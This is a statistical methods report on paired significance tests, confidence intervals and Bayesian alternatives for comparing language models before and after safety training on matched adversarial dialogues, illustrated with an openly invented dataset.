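# Significance tests and effect sizes for comparing trained and untrained small language models on matched dialogues

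## What is compared, and what a test of the difference asks

Developers often train a conversational language model further to behave better when a user is hostile, manipulative or persistent. Better behaviour might mean keeping to a correct answer while the user insists on a wrong one, or refusing a harmful request however the user rephrases it. To find out whether the training worked, the developers run the model from before and after training on the same test conversations and compare the scores. The models discussed here are small, with roughly one to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The test sets are often small too, with a few dozen or a few hundred dialogues.

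A model may score higher after training because of the training, or because of chance in which dialogues were in the test set, what the models replied, or how the scorer judged borderline answers. Significance tests and confidence intervals assess how far chance could explain a difference. An effect size measures how large the difference is, which is separate from how surprising it would be by chance.

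### The experiment

The comparison starts with an "untrained" model, meaning one that has not yet had the training under study. It has already learned from a large body of text, and usually from examples of following instructions as well. For example, *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) began with a three-billion-parameter customer-service agent for a bank. The agent had already learned to imitate example answers and gone through a first round of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that earn a higher reward score. *RL-ADA* then trained it in further rounds against a second model that played a devious customer, and compared the agent before and after those rounds.

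Both versions of the model get the same test dialogues, which should be absent from the training data. Researchers commonly run these matched dialogues in one of two ways. Two of the seven multi-turn test protocols in *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety training on models as small as one billion parameters, replay fixed user turns, so each model gets identical user messages. In *RLVER* (2025), which trained a seven-billion-parameter model to be more empathetic, a simulated user reacts to each reply for up to ten turns. The two conversations start the same way and then diverge, so they still form a pair but are less closely matched than conversations with fixed user turns.

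A judge then scores every dialogue. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model, and it must treat both versions alike. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls for the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It also calls for checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It allows more flexibility in prompts and settings, since some evaluators want each model's best performance. A before-and-after comparison has less room for such flexibility, because if the prompt changes along with the model, nobody can tell which change affected the score. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing, but the same reasoning applies here. In *TRACE*, the judge also does not see which training method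 produced a reply.

The result is a table with one row per dialogue. Each row holds the trained model's score, the untrained model's score and the paired difference (trained minus untrained). *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, takes the whole table as input, not just the two average scores.

### What the judge records

The simplest outcome is pass or fail, but the result can depend on what counts as a pass. In the bank study, the strict pass rate doubled from 25% to 50%, while the rate of outright failure stayed at 33%, so counting failures would have shown no gain. The two measures could differ because many dialogues were neither strict passes nor outright failures. A pass also required a minimum level of the reward that the training had maximised, so the test was not fully independent of the training. *TRACE* counts an attack as successful if any turn succeeds, so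 a longer conversation gives an attack more chances to succeed.

A model can also pass a test without showing the behaviour being tested. *SPINE* (2026), a study of models under sustained pressure to agree, includes a base model that often repeated one fixed reply. When that reply still stated the correct position, the scoring rule counted it as holding firm, and the researchers dropped the model from their later analyses. In a before-and-after comparison, an untrained model like this would have an inflated pass rate, making the training look less useful than it was.

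Graded scores keep more detail. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) includes a stress test that scores models from 1 to 4 on dialogues with difficult simulated users. With users who contradicted themselves, the model that had only imitated examples averaged 3.56 and the fully trained model averaged 3.76. With users attempting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), both scored 4.00, the top of the scale, so no improvement could have shown. Researchers sometimes divide a graded score into categories afterwards. *RLVER*, for example, also derives rates of success and failure from a 0-to-100 emotion score.

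In a head-to-head comparison, the judge sees both replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. This gives one verdict per dialogue and no separate score for either model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) summarises such verdicts as wins minus losses, divided by the number of test items, with ties counting as zero. A model can win this way even if it behaves badly, as long as the other behaves worse.

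### Sixty invented dialogues

This report uses an invented dataset throughout. A small model was trained with reinforcement learning to resist manipulative users. The trained and untrained models each answered the same 60 dialogues once, and a judge scored each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

| Trained model | Untrained model | Paired difference | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0 | 26 |
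| Pass | Fail | +1 | 13 |
| Fail | Pass | −1 | 4 |
| Fail | Fail | 0 | 17 |

The trained model passes 26 + 13 = 39 dialogues, or 65%, and the untrained model passes 26 + 4 = 30, or 50%. The difference of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the 17 discordant pairs, which are the dialogues that one model passes and the other fails.

### The dialogues as a sample

For these 60 dialogues alone, 39 is more than 30, and no test is needed. A test becomes useful when the dialogues are treated as a sample from a larger collection. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating test items as random draws from a "super-population", an infinite, unseen collection of items that could equally well have been in the test. A developer wants to know the average score over that whole collection, which the observed average estimates.

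Miller splits each score into two parts, s = x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that dialogue over many attempts and ε is the difference between one attempt's score and that average. If a model passes a dialogue seven times in ten, x is 0.7, and a single attempt gives an ε of +0.3 or −0.7. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the resulting uncertainty into data noise, which comes from sampling a particular set of dialogues, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same dialogue differently each time.

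Sometimes only the listed items matter. Wang's example is a driving-theory test with public questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. In such cases there is no data noise, only prediction noise. If each model also gave the same reply to a given dialogue every time, neither kind of noise would affect the nine-dialogue lead.

*New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. In its analysis of 22 models, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant measure for adversarial dialogue, because real users will not repeat the test set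 word for word.

### The vocabulary of a test

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if the experiment were repeated many times with fresh dialogues. For a paired comparison, Miller computes it by dividing the standard deviation of the paired differences (a measure of how widely they spread) by the square root of the number of dialogues. For the invented data, this gives about 6.6 percentage points.

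The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, which here is that the two models have equal pass rates over the whole population of dialogues. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. A gap of 15 points is 2.3 standard errors from zero. The usual bell-curve approximation gives a p-value of about 0.02, though it is rough for 60 pass-or-fail pairs. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at or below the significance level, a cut-off fixed in advance and usually set at 0.05.

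Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 ways of misreading these terms. The most common is to read a p-value of 0.02 as a 2% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability of that hypothesis. They also stress that a small p-value may mean that some other assumption is false. Here, those assumptions include that the dialogues are independent draws, that the judge is consistent, and that nobody chose this test set because the result looked good. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such mistakes widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

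A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. Miller computes it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives a range of about 2 to 28 points. If many teams ran valid experiments and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call this share coverage, and it describes the procedure rather than the chance that any single interval contains the true value. The interval is more useful to a developer than the p-value because it shows that the training may have done almost nothing or raised the pass rate by more than 25 percentage points.

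Power is the probability, calculated before the experiment, that the test will be significant if a true difference of a stated size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues point out that even with 80% power, two studies of the same real effect will both reach significance only 64% of the time, and in 32% of cases only one will.

### Why pairing helps

Wang uses school exams to explain pairing. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the ten-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence of a difference between the students.

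In symbols, with A for the trained model's score on a dialogue and B for the untrained model's:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much a model's scores vary from dialogue to dialogue. Covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together. When both models score high on the same dialogues and low on the same ones, the covariance is positive, and the difference between their scores varies less than it would if the scores were unrelated. This is likely when one model is a further-trained copy of the other.

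For a pass-or-fail score with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). The invented data give:

- Var(A) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275
- Var(B) = 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.2500
- Cov(A, B) = 26/60 − 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.1083
- Var(A − B) = 0.2275 + 0.2500 − 0.2167 = 0.2608

An analyst who ignored the pairing would omit the covariance and get a standard error of √(0.4775/60), or 8.9 points. Including the covariance reduces it to √(0.2608/60), or 6.6 points. The paired 95% interval excludes zero, but the unpaired interval includes it, running from about −2 to 32 points. Without pairing, the developers would need about 110 separate dialogues for each model to get the same precision.

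Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.45 here. When the two variances are equal, the fraction removed equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but this is a slip, because 1/6 minus twice 1/24 is 1/12, not 1/9.) Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, on many tests, the paired variance is close to the variance of one model's scores. The invented data fit this pattern fairly well, with a paired variance of 0.26 and single-model variances of 0.23 and 0.25. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is an open question whether adversarial dialogues follow the same pattern.

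The full table matters because the two pass rates alone don't determine the paired standard error. With pass rates of 65% and 50% on 60 dialogues, the number of discordant pairs can range from 9 to 51, and the paired standard error from 4.6 to 11.7 points. At the upper end, the covariance is negative, so the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one.

Published comparisons often report only totals, but the unpaired standard error can still be calculated from them. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tested models of seven to nine billion parameters on the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning, and their before-and-after tables have no error bars. On one outside test of 200 items, the rate at which a model went along with a wrong answer suggested by the user fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The unpaired standard error is at most about 4.8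 points if the items are independent, so the 16.5-point drop is well beyond what data and prediction noise would explain. For the bank agent's rise from 25% to 50% on 12 test scenarios, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 19 points if each scenario counts once. Narayanan and colleagues averaged over two runs, which would narrow it somewhat, and they tell readers to treat the result "as indicative".

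### Three claims that sound alike

"The trained model does better" can mean that this trained model beats this untrained one on these 60 dialogues. It did so once, in the recorded answers. Whether it would do so again on the same dialogues depends only on prediction noise. The standard error of 6.6 points also includes data noise, so it overstates the uncertainty about this narrow claim, but one answer per dialogue is not enough to estimate by how much.

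It can also mean that this trained model beats this untrained one on dialogues of this kind. The interval from 2 to 28 points applies to that claim, but it is reliable only to the extent that the 60 dialogues resemble random draws from a population we can describe. If one person wrote them all, the population is dialogues that this person would write. Sixty variations on a dozen scenarios would also carry less information than 60 independent dialogues.

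Most readers take away a still broader claim, that the training method produces better models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an "artifact", one particular trained model, from conclusions about the "procedure" that made it. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, so a second run with a new random seed gives a different model. They therefore trained the language model BERT 25 times and proposed a method that resamples both the training runs and the test items.

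The invented experiment has only one training run, so its sample size for this purpose is one, and adding test dialogues would not change that. Differences between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that they exceeded the effect of every data or recipe change it tested on a 35-billion-parameter model. For the same reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026) rejects a two-point reinforcement learning gain from a single seed as indefensible. A 15-point gain is more likely to hold up despite such variation, but the size of the variation cannot be estimated from the 60 rows.

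## Tests and intervals for pass-or-fail outcomes

The p-value of about 0.02 for the invented dialogues came from a bell-curve approximation. When every outcome is a pass or a fail, an analyst can get a more accurate p-value by counting the possible results. The standard method is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) lists it for tables of right and wrong classifications and recommends a paired test whenever two systems run on the same data.

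### The discordant pairs as coin tosses

Over the whole population of dialogues, each model's pass rate is the share that both models pass plus the share that only that model passes. The first share is the same for both models, so their pass rates are equal exactly when the second share is also the same. Under the null hypothesis of equal pass rates, a dialogue on which the models disagree is therefore equally likely to favour either one. The 17 discordant pairs then behave like 17 tosses of a fair coin, and the test measures how surprising 13 heads and 4 tails would be.

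The 43 dialogues on which the models agree do not affect the p-value. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of pairs of twins in which one twin gets a treatment. The test uses only the pairs in which one twin passes and the other fails. The pairs that agree still affect the size of the improvement, because they count toward the total. A split of 13 to 4 is a gain of 15 percentage points in 60 dialogues but only 1.5 points in 600, with the same p-value.

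Seventeen coin tosses can produce 2¹⁷ = 131,072 equally likely sequences. Of these, 1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 = 3,214 contain four or fewer tails, a probability of 0.0245. Doubling that probability to include results equally lopsided in the untrained model's favour gives a p-value of 0.049. The calculation assumes the tosses are independent, which may be false if several dialogues come from the same scenario.

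### Four versions of the test

This count is the exact version of McNemar's test. Three other versions are common, and they give different p-values for the same table.

| Version | Calculation for 13 against 4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 × 3,214 / 131,072 | 0.049 |
| Mid-p | exact p-value minus the probability of exactly 4 tails (0.018) | 0.031 |
| Chi-squared | (13 − 4)² / 17 = 4.76 | 0.029 |
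| Chi-squared with continuity correction | (13 − 4 − 1)² / 17 = 3.76 | 0.052 |

The chi-squared tests replace the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve. The four results differ because the tests include different amounts of the observed outcome in the tail. In a bar chart of the coin-toss probabilities for the trained model's lead (its wins minus its losses), each bar is two units wide, because the lead must be an odd number with 17 discordant pairs. The bar for a lead of 9 therefore stretches from 8 to 10. The exact test includes the whole bar in the tail, and the continuity-corrected chi-squared test approximates this by measuring the area under the curve from 8 upwards. The mid-p test includes half the bar, and the uncorrected chi-squared test measures from 9, the middle of the bar. The first two tests therefore give results near 0.05, and the other two give results near 0.03.

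Counting the whole bar is the cautious choice, but it can make the test too strict, because the exact p-value can only take certain values. With 16 discordant pairs, a 12–4 split gives an exact p-value of 0.077 and a 13–3 split gives 0.021, with nothing in between. An analyst who uses the 0.05 cut-off will then get a false positive only 2.1% of the time when there is no true difference, instead of the intended 5%. The stricter test also misses more real differences. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018) explain that an ideal p-value would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Exact p-values for counts tend to be too large, while mid-p values average 0.5, as they should.

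With exactly 17 discordant pairs, the tests disagree less than they appear to in the table. A 13–4 split is significant under the exact, mid-p and uncorrected chi-squared tests, but a 12–5 split is not, so all three have the same false-positive rate, 4.9%. Only the continuity-corrected test requires a 14–3 split, which lowers its rate to 1.3%.

Analysts do not know in advance how many discordant pairs they will get, so a test's average behaviour matters more. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, pass rate and strength of association between the paired outcomes. The sample sizes ran from 10 to 100 pairs, and the intended false-positive rate was 5%.

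| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Combinations above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Chi-squared | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | none |

The averages are lower than they would be in a typical study because the grid gives a lot of weight to pass rates near 0% and 100%, but this hardly affects the ranking. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test for any situation, and the uncorrected chi-squared test for researchers who can accept frequent but small breaches of the 5% level. They advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions in all cases, which reverses the traditional advice to use the exact test for small samples. They calculated that detecting a 25-point difference with 80% power takes an average of 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the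 mid-p test.

The same paper also examined a more complex exact test, which considers every possible table with the same total number of pairs, including concordant pairs. This test performed about as well as the mid-p test but needed specialised software.

In two medical examples from the same study, the choice of version decides whether the p-value falls below 0.05. The first example covered 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, and the discordant pairs split 7 to 1. The chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.034, the mid-p test 0.039 and the exact test 0.070. The second covered 161 cancer patients and had a 16 to 6 split, with p-values of 0.033, 0.035 and 0.053 in the same order. It was almost eight times as large but had only 22 discordant pairs, and the number of discordant pairs determines how much the versions differ.

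### Choosing the version in advance

Whether 13–4 is significant depends partly on which version of the test the developer uses, so the developer has to choose one before seeing the results. P-values of 0.049 and 0.052 represent practically the same evidence, but a reader who sees only "significant" or "not significant" would think the evidence was different.

Picking the smallest of the four p-values would do limited harm by itself, because the smallest usually comes from the chi-squared test, whose false-positive rate never exceeded 5.4% in calculations by Fagerland and colleagues. Using different tests for different outcomes is a greater risk. A developer could use the chi-squared test to report that training improved resistance to manipulation, and the continuity-corrected test to report that it did not significantly increase unhelpful refusals. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing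 the direction of the result is worse, because it halves the p-value.

A written rule can base the choice of test on the number of discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* (2017), which compared systems for labelling medical papers, used the mid-p test when there were fewer than 20 discordant pairs and the chi-squared test otherwise. *TRIAGE* (2026), guidance on assessing clinical AI models, describes the mid-p version as often preferred for small and moderate samples. Following either paper would give a p-value of 0.031 for the 60 dialogues.

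### Tests that ignore the pairing

Many researchers would compare 39 passes out of 60 with 30 out of 60 using a two-proportion z test. This test pools the two groups, which gives an overall pass rate of 57.5% and a standard error of 9.0 points for the difference. The 15-point gap is then 1.66 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.10. Fisher's exact test takes the 69 passes among the 120 answers as fixed and calculates how often a random reshuffling would give the trained model at least 39 of them. Its two-sided p-value is 0.14.

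Both tests treat the answers as if they came from 120 separate dialogues, which usually makes the p-value too large when the models tend to pass the same dialogues. The size of the error depends on the number of discordant pairs. The z test gives a p-value of 0.10 whatever that number is. If the trained model had passed all 30 dialogues that the untrained model passed, plus nine more, the discordant pairs would split 9 to 0 and the chi-squared version of McNemar's test would give 0.003. If the models had disagreed on 51 dialogues, split 30 to 21, McNemar's test would give 0.21.

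*Biostatistics*, a guide to interpreting two-by-two tables, includes a medical example with the same before-and-after structure. Among 156 patients, the proportion who could walk more than 500 metres rose from 40.4% before surgery to 51.3% after. Thirty-seven patients improved past that mark and 20 fell below it, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.024. A z test that treated the before and after results as coming from different patients would give 0.053.

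A less obvious mistake is to run a standard chi-squared test of association on the correct paired table. With the counts 26, 13, 4 and 17, this gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The test measures whether the two models tend to pass the same dialogues, so the small p-value does not show that training worked. A further-trained copy of a model would be expected to pass many of the same dialogues as the original even if the training had achieved nothing.

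### From a test to an interval

The normal-theory interval from the previous section runs from 2.1 to 27.9 points. For pass-or-fail data, its standard error needs only the discordant counts and the total:

√(13 + 4 − (13 − 4)²/60) / 60 = 0.066

The chi-squared version of McNemar's test leaves the subtracted term out of the standard error formula, since that term is zero if the models are equally good. The standard error is then 0.069, which is why the test gives a p-value of 0.029 and the earlier approximation gave 0.02. The interval and the test can therefore disagree. If 60 dialogues produced a 10–3 split, the interval would run from 0.3 to 23.1 points, excluding zero, but the test would give a p-value of 0.052.

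The normal-theory interval has a more serious fault when the models rarely disagree. If there are no discordant pairs, the estimated difference and its standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width. If two models truly disagree on 1% of dialogues, more than half of 60-dialogue tests would contain no disagreement, and the resulting intervals would imply that the difference is known exactly.

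Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated the coverage of ten methods at 9,100 combinations of sample size and underlying probabilities, with between 10 and 100 pairs. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal-theory method contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and in the worst case almost never. Average coverage stayed below 90% even with 50 to 100 pairs. The method does worst when the rate of disagreement is low, as it was in many of his combinations (the median was 19%). The rate in the invented data is 28%, which makes a severe failure less likely.

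#### Wilson's interval for one pass rate

Newcombe's remedy starts from an interval for a single pass rate that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. The normal-theory method computes a standard error from the observed pass rate and goes 1.96 of these in each direction. Wilson's method works from the possible true rates instead. It keeps every true rate θ that satisfies

|observed rate − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

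so each candidate rate has its own standard error. Solving this as a quadratic equation gives limits that always lie between 0% and 100%. For the trained model's 39 passes out of 60, they are 52.4% and 75.8%. For the untrained model's 30 out of 60, they are 37.7% and 62.3%.

The two intervals overlap, but this does not rule out a significant difference, partly because separate intervals contain no information about how the outcomes are paired.

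#### Newcombe's interval for the difference

To get an interval for the difference D, Newcombe combines the distances from each pass rate to its Wilson limits. The difference would be smallest if the trained model's true rate were near the bottom of its interval and the untrained model's near the top of its own, so the lower limit uses those two distances. The upper limit uses the opposite pair:

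lower = D − √(l₁² − 2φl₁u₂ + u₂²)

upper = D + √(u₁² − 2φu₁l₂ + l₂²)

Here l and u are the distances down to the lower limit and up to the upper limit, with 1 for the trained model and 2 for the untrained model. The correlation φ accounts for the pairing. In the invented data the ordinary correlation is 0.45, but Newcombe's preferred method shrinks a positive correlation slightly by subtracting half the number of pairs from the numerator:

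φ = (26 × 17 − 13 × 4 − 30) / √(39 × 21 × 30 × 30) = 0.42

The distances l₁ = 0.126, u₁ = 0.108 and l₂ = u₂ = 0.123 give an interval from 1.6 to 27.5 points. Across Newcombe's 9,100 combinations, this method's coverage averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90.3%. *Paired Proportions*, a help page for the statistics package StatsDirect, includes a short script for the method.

#### Tango's interval

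Tango's interval, also from 1998, extends Wilson's reasoning directly to the difference. For each candidate difference, it finds the rate of disagreement that best fits the data and uses that rate to compute a standard error. It keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed difference. For a candidate of zero, this calculation is the same as McNemar's uncorrected chi-squared test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant at the 5% level. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (2025) cites the same agreement between Tango's interval and its matching test as an advantage in clinical trials.

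| Method | 95% interval for the 15-point gain |
|---|---|
| Normal theory | 2.1 to 27.9 points |
| Newcombe | 1.6 to 27.5 points |
| Tango | 1.7 to 28.6 points |

*Paired contrasts* (2026), part of the documentation for ratesci, a software package for such intervals, recommends a refined version of Tango's method and describes the coverage of Newcombe-type intervals as inferior. The choice hardly matters for the 60 dialogues, since the limits differ by at most about one point.

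### The dispute over the central limit theorem

The normal-theory interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve more and more closely as the number of scores grows. Miller recommends this interval for language model tests in general, arguing that it applies whenever the scores have finite variance and the questions are numerous. He therefore considers the bootstrap mostly unnecessary. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the spread of averages across new datasets, each drawn at random from the observed one with repeats allowed. Miller would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or statistics that are not simple averages.

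Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept normal-theory intervals for tests with thousands of questions. They object to using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred, which are becoming more common because expert-written questions are expensive. In one of their examples, a tool-use test with 20 questions, the intervals for some models extended beyond 100%, and others shrank to a single point.

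#### Simulations with one model

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests using 100 true pass rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true pass rate. Repeating the procedure five times changed the coverage figures very little.

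With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Both sides of the dispute advise against the bootstrap here, Miller because it adds nothing and Bowyer and colleagues because it has the same weakness. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval both came close to the intended coverage at every size. The Bayesian method starts with a distribution for the pass rate (the prior) and updates it using the data.

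The 92.5% is an average over all possible pass rates, and coverage is worst near 0% and 100%. With 60 dialogues and a true pass rate of 50%, the normal-theory interval covers the true rate just under 95% of the time. With a true pass rate of 95%, it does so only about 81% of the time. This matters for safety training because a successful model may pass nearly every test dialogue.

#### Simulations with two models

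When two models answered different questions, or when only their totals were available, the normal-theory interval for the difference again had coverage far below the target in small samples. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test, which use an odds ratio instead of a difference, were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues also tried replacing the normal distribution with the t-distribution, a common small-sample adjustment. This improved coverage but made the intervals too wide to be useful at the smallest sample sizes. At 60 dialogues, the adjustment changes the paired interval only slightly, to between 1.7 and 28.3 points.

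For paired comparisons, they simulated two models' results on the same questions, usually with a positive correlation. In small samples, the paired normal-theory and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the target, while coverage of their paired Bayesian interval stayed close to it. They conclude that "all non-Bayesian methods" perform badly in this setting, but they did not test Newcombe's or Tango's paired intervals. The simulations are therefore evidence against the normal-theory interval, but do not show whether a Bayesian method is better than a good conventional one.

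The two camps differ partly in emphasis. Miller's recommendation assumes a large number of questions, and he suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000, although he applies the formula to a 164-question coding test in a worked example. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the theorem becomes safe, because that depends on the data. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so an analyst loses nothing by using them at every sample size. That argument is persuasive for paired pass-or-fail data, although in the invented example the alternatives change either end of the interval by at most about a point. The choice would matter more for the bank agent's 12 scenarios.

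### A Bayesian model of paired results

The paired model of Bowyer and colleagues gives each dialogue two hidden scores, one for each language model. Each score follows a bell curve, and a language model passes a dialogue when its score is above zero. The centre of each curve therefore determines that language model's pass rate. When the two scores are positively correlated, the language models tend to pass the same dialogues. The paired model's three unknowns are the two pass rates and the correlation.

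Before seeing any data, the analyst assigns each unknown a prior. Both pass rates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The prior for the correlation favours positive values and has an average of one third. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random combinations of the three unknowns from the priors.
2. For each combination, compute the probability of each of the four outcomes: both pass, only the trained model passes, only the untrained model passes, and both fail.
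3. Weight the combination by how well it predicts the observed table. For the invented data, this means raising the four probabilities to the powers 26, 13, 4 and 17 and multiplying them.
4. Draw again from the 10,000 combinations in proportion to their weights, and record the difference in pass rates each time.
5. Take the middle 95% of those differences as the interval.

The result is a 95% credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, given the statistical model and the priors. The same posterior draws give the probability that the trained model is better.

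A simpler Bayesian calculation agrees closely with McNemar's test. It leaves out the hidden scores and treats all possible values of the four outcome probabilities as equally likely beforehand. For the invented data, the interval is then about 1 to 27 points, and the probability that the trained model is better is 98.5%. The remaining 1.5% is half the mid-p value of 0.031, an identity that holds for any split of discordant pairs. With this prior, the two approaches therefore differ only in how the analyst interprets the number.

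Bowyer and colleagues also consider an unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable alternative that is easier to program. But it is a poor choice for a before-and-after comparison, because for the invented data it would run from about −3 to 32 points.

#### Objections about priors

Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors, which favor no particular level of performance for either model. They argue that the data therefore determine the result, in response to the usual objection that a Bayesian prior can influence it. They acknowledge that a more informative prior could narrow the interval, but the knowledge needed to choose one is seldom available, and a badly chosen prior would introduce bias.

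Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations cannot settle this objection, because they drew the true pass rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. They also ran more informative tests in which the two did not match, generating pass rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83% but still analysing the data with flat priors. For single models, the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew. For paired comparisons, the Bayesian intervals' coverage approached the target at least as quickly as that of the normal-theory intervals.

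They also fixed the pass rates at particular values. When the two models were equally good, the paired Bayesian and normal-theory intervals had very similar coverage. As the gap between the models widened, the Bayesian interval became the more reliable one.

These priors may not suit a before-and-after comparison. Two independent flat priors imply an average gap of 33 points between the models, which is a lot to expect between a model and a further-trained copy of it. The prior for the correlation may be too low. In the invented data, the hidden scores would need a correlation of nearly 0.7 to match the table, well above the prior average of one third. Sixty dialogues are enough to move the estimate much of the way from the prior towards the data, but with a dozen the prior would have considerable influence. An analyst can check this by repeating the calculation with a different prior. This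 takes little time, since the slowest calculation that Bowyer and colleagues timed took a fifth of a second.

### When a model passes every dialogue

If further training raises the trained model's score to 60 out of 60, the normal-theory standard error for its pass rate is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling from 60 passes always produces 60 passes. Both intervals exclude a true failure rate of one dialogue in 50, although a model with that rate would pass all 60 about 30% of the time.

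For 60 passes out of 60, Wilson's interval runs from 94.0% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior runs from 94.1% to 99.96%. The Bayesian upper limit falls just short of 100% because the method cuts 2.5% from each end, so it is not evidence that the model must sometimes fail. The lower limit is the useful one because it shows that a true failure rate of up to about 6% is still compatible with the data.

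The paired comparison can still be informative when one model has a perfect score. If the trained model passed all 60 dialogues and the untrained model passed 50, the discordant pairs would split 10 to 0, and the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.002. If both models passed all 60, there would be no discordant pairs, so the chi-squared formula would divide zero by zero and the exact p-value would be 1. The normal-theory interval for the difference would have zero width, which a careless reader could take as proof that training changed nothing. Newcombe's and Tango's intervals would both run from −6 to +6 points.

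## Tests for graded scores

With pass-or-fail scores, every non-zero paired difference is +1 or −1, so McNemar's test is based only on how many there are of each. When a judge scores replies from 1 to 5, the differences vary in size. The standard tests for graded scores differ mainly in how they use those sizes.

### Twelve graded dialogues

Suppose a judge scores both models on 12 independent dialogues, separate from the earlier 60. The paired differences are +1, +1, +1, +2, 0, 0, +1, −1, +2, 0, +1 and −1. The trained model does better on seven dialogues, worse on two and the same on three. Its average score is higher by 7/12, or about 0.58 points.

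| Test | Null hypothesis | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | The mean difference is zero | 0.07 |
| Sign | Gains and losses are equally likely | 0.18 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.11 |
| Sign-flip permutation | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.12 |
| Paired bootstrap | The mean difference is zero | 0.047 |

All five tests assume the dialogues are independent. Only the bootstrap gives a significant result at the 0.05 level, and it is the test that researchers most often warn against for samples this small.

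#### The paired t test

The t test divides the mean difference by its standard error. The 12 differences have a standard deviation of 0.996, so the standard error is 0.996/√12 = 0.288 and t is 0.583/0.288 = 2.03. The p-value comes from the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve because the standard deviation is an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −0.05 to 1.22 points.

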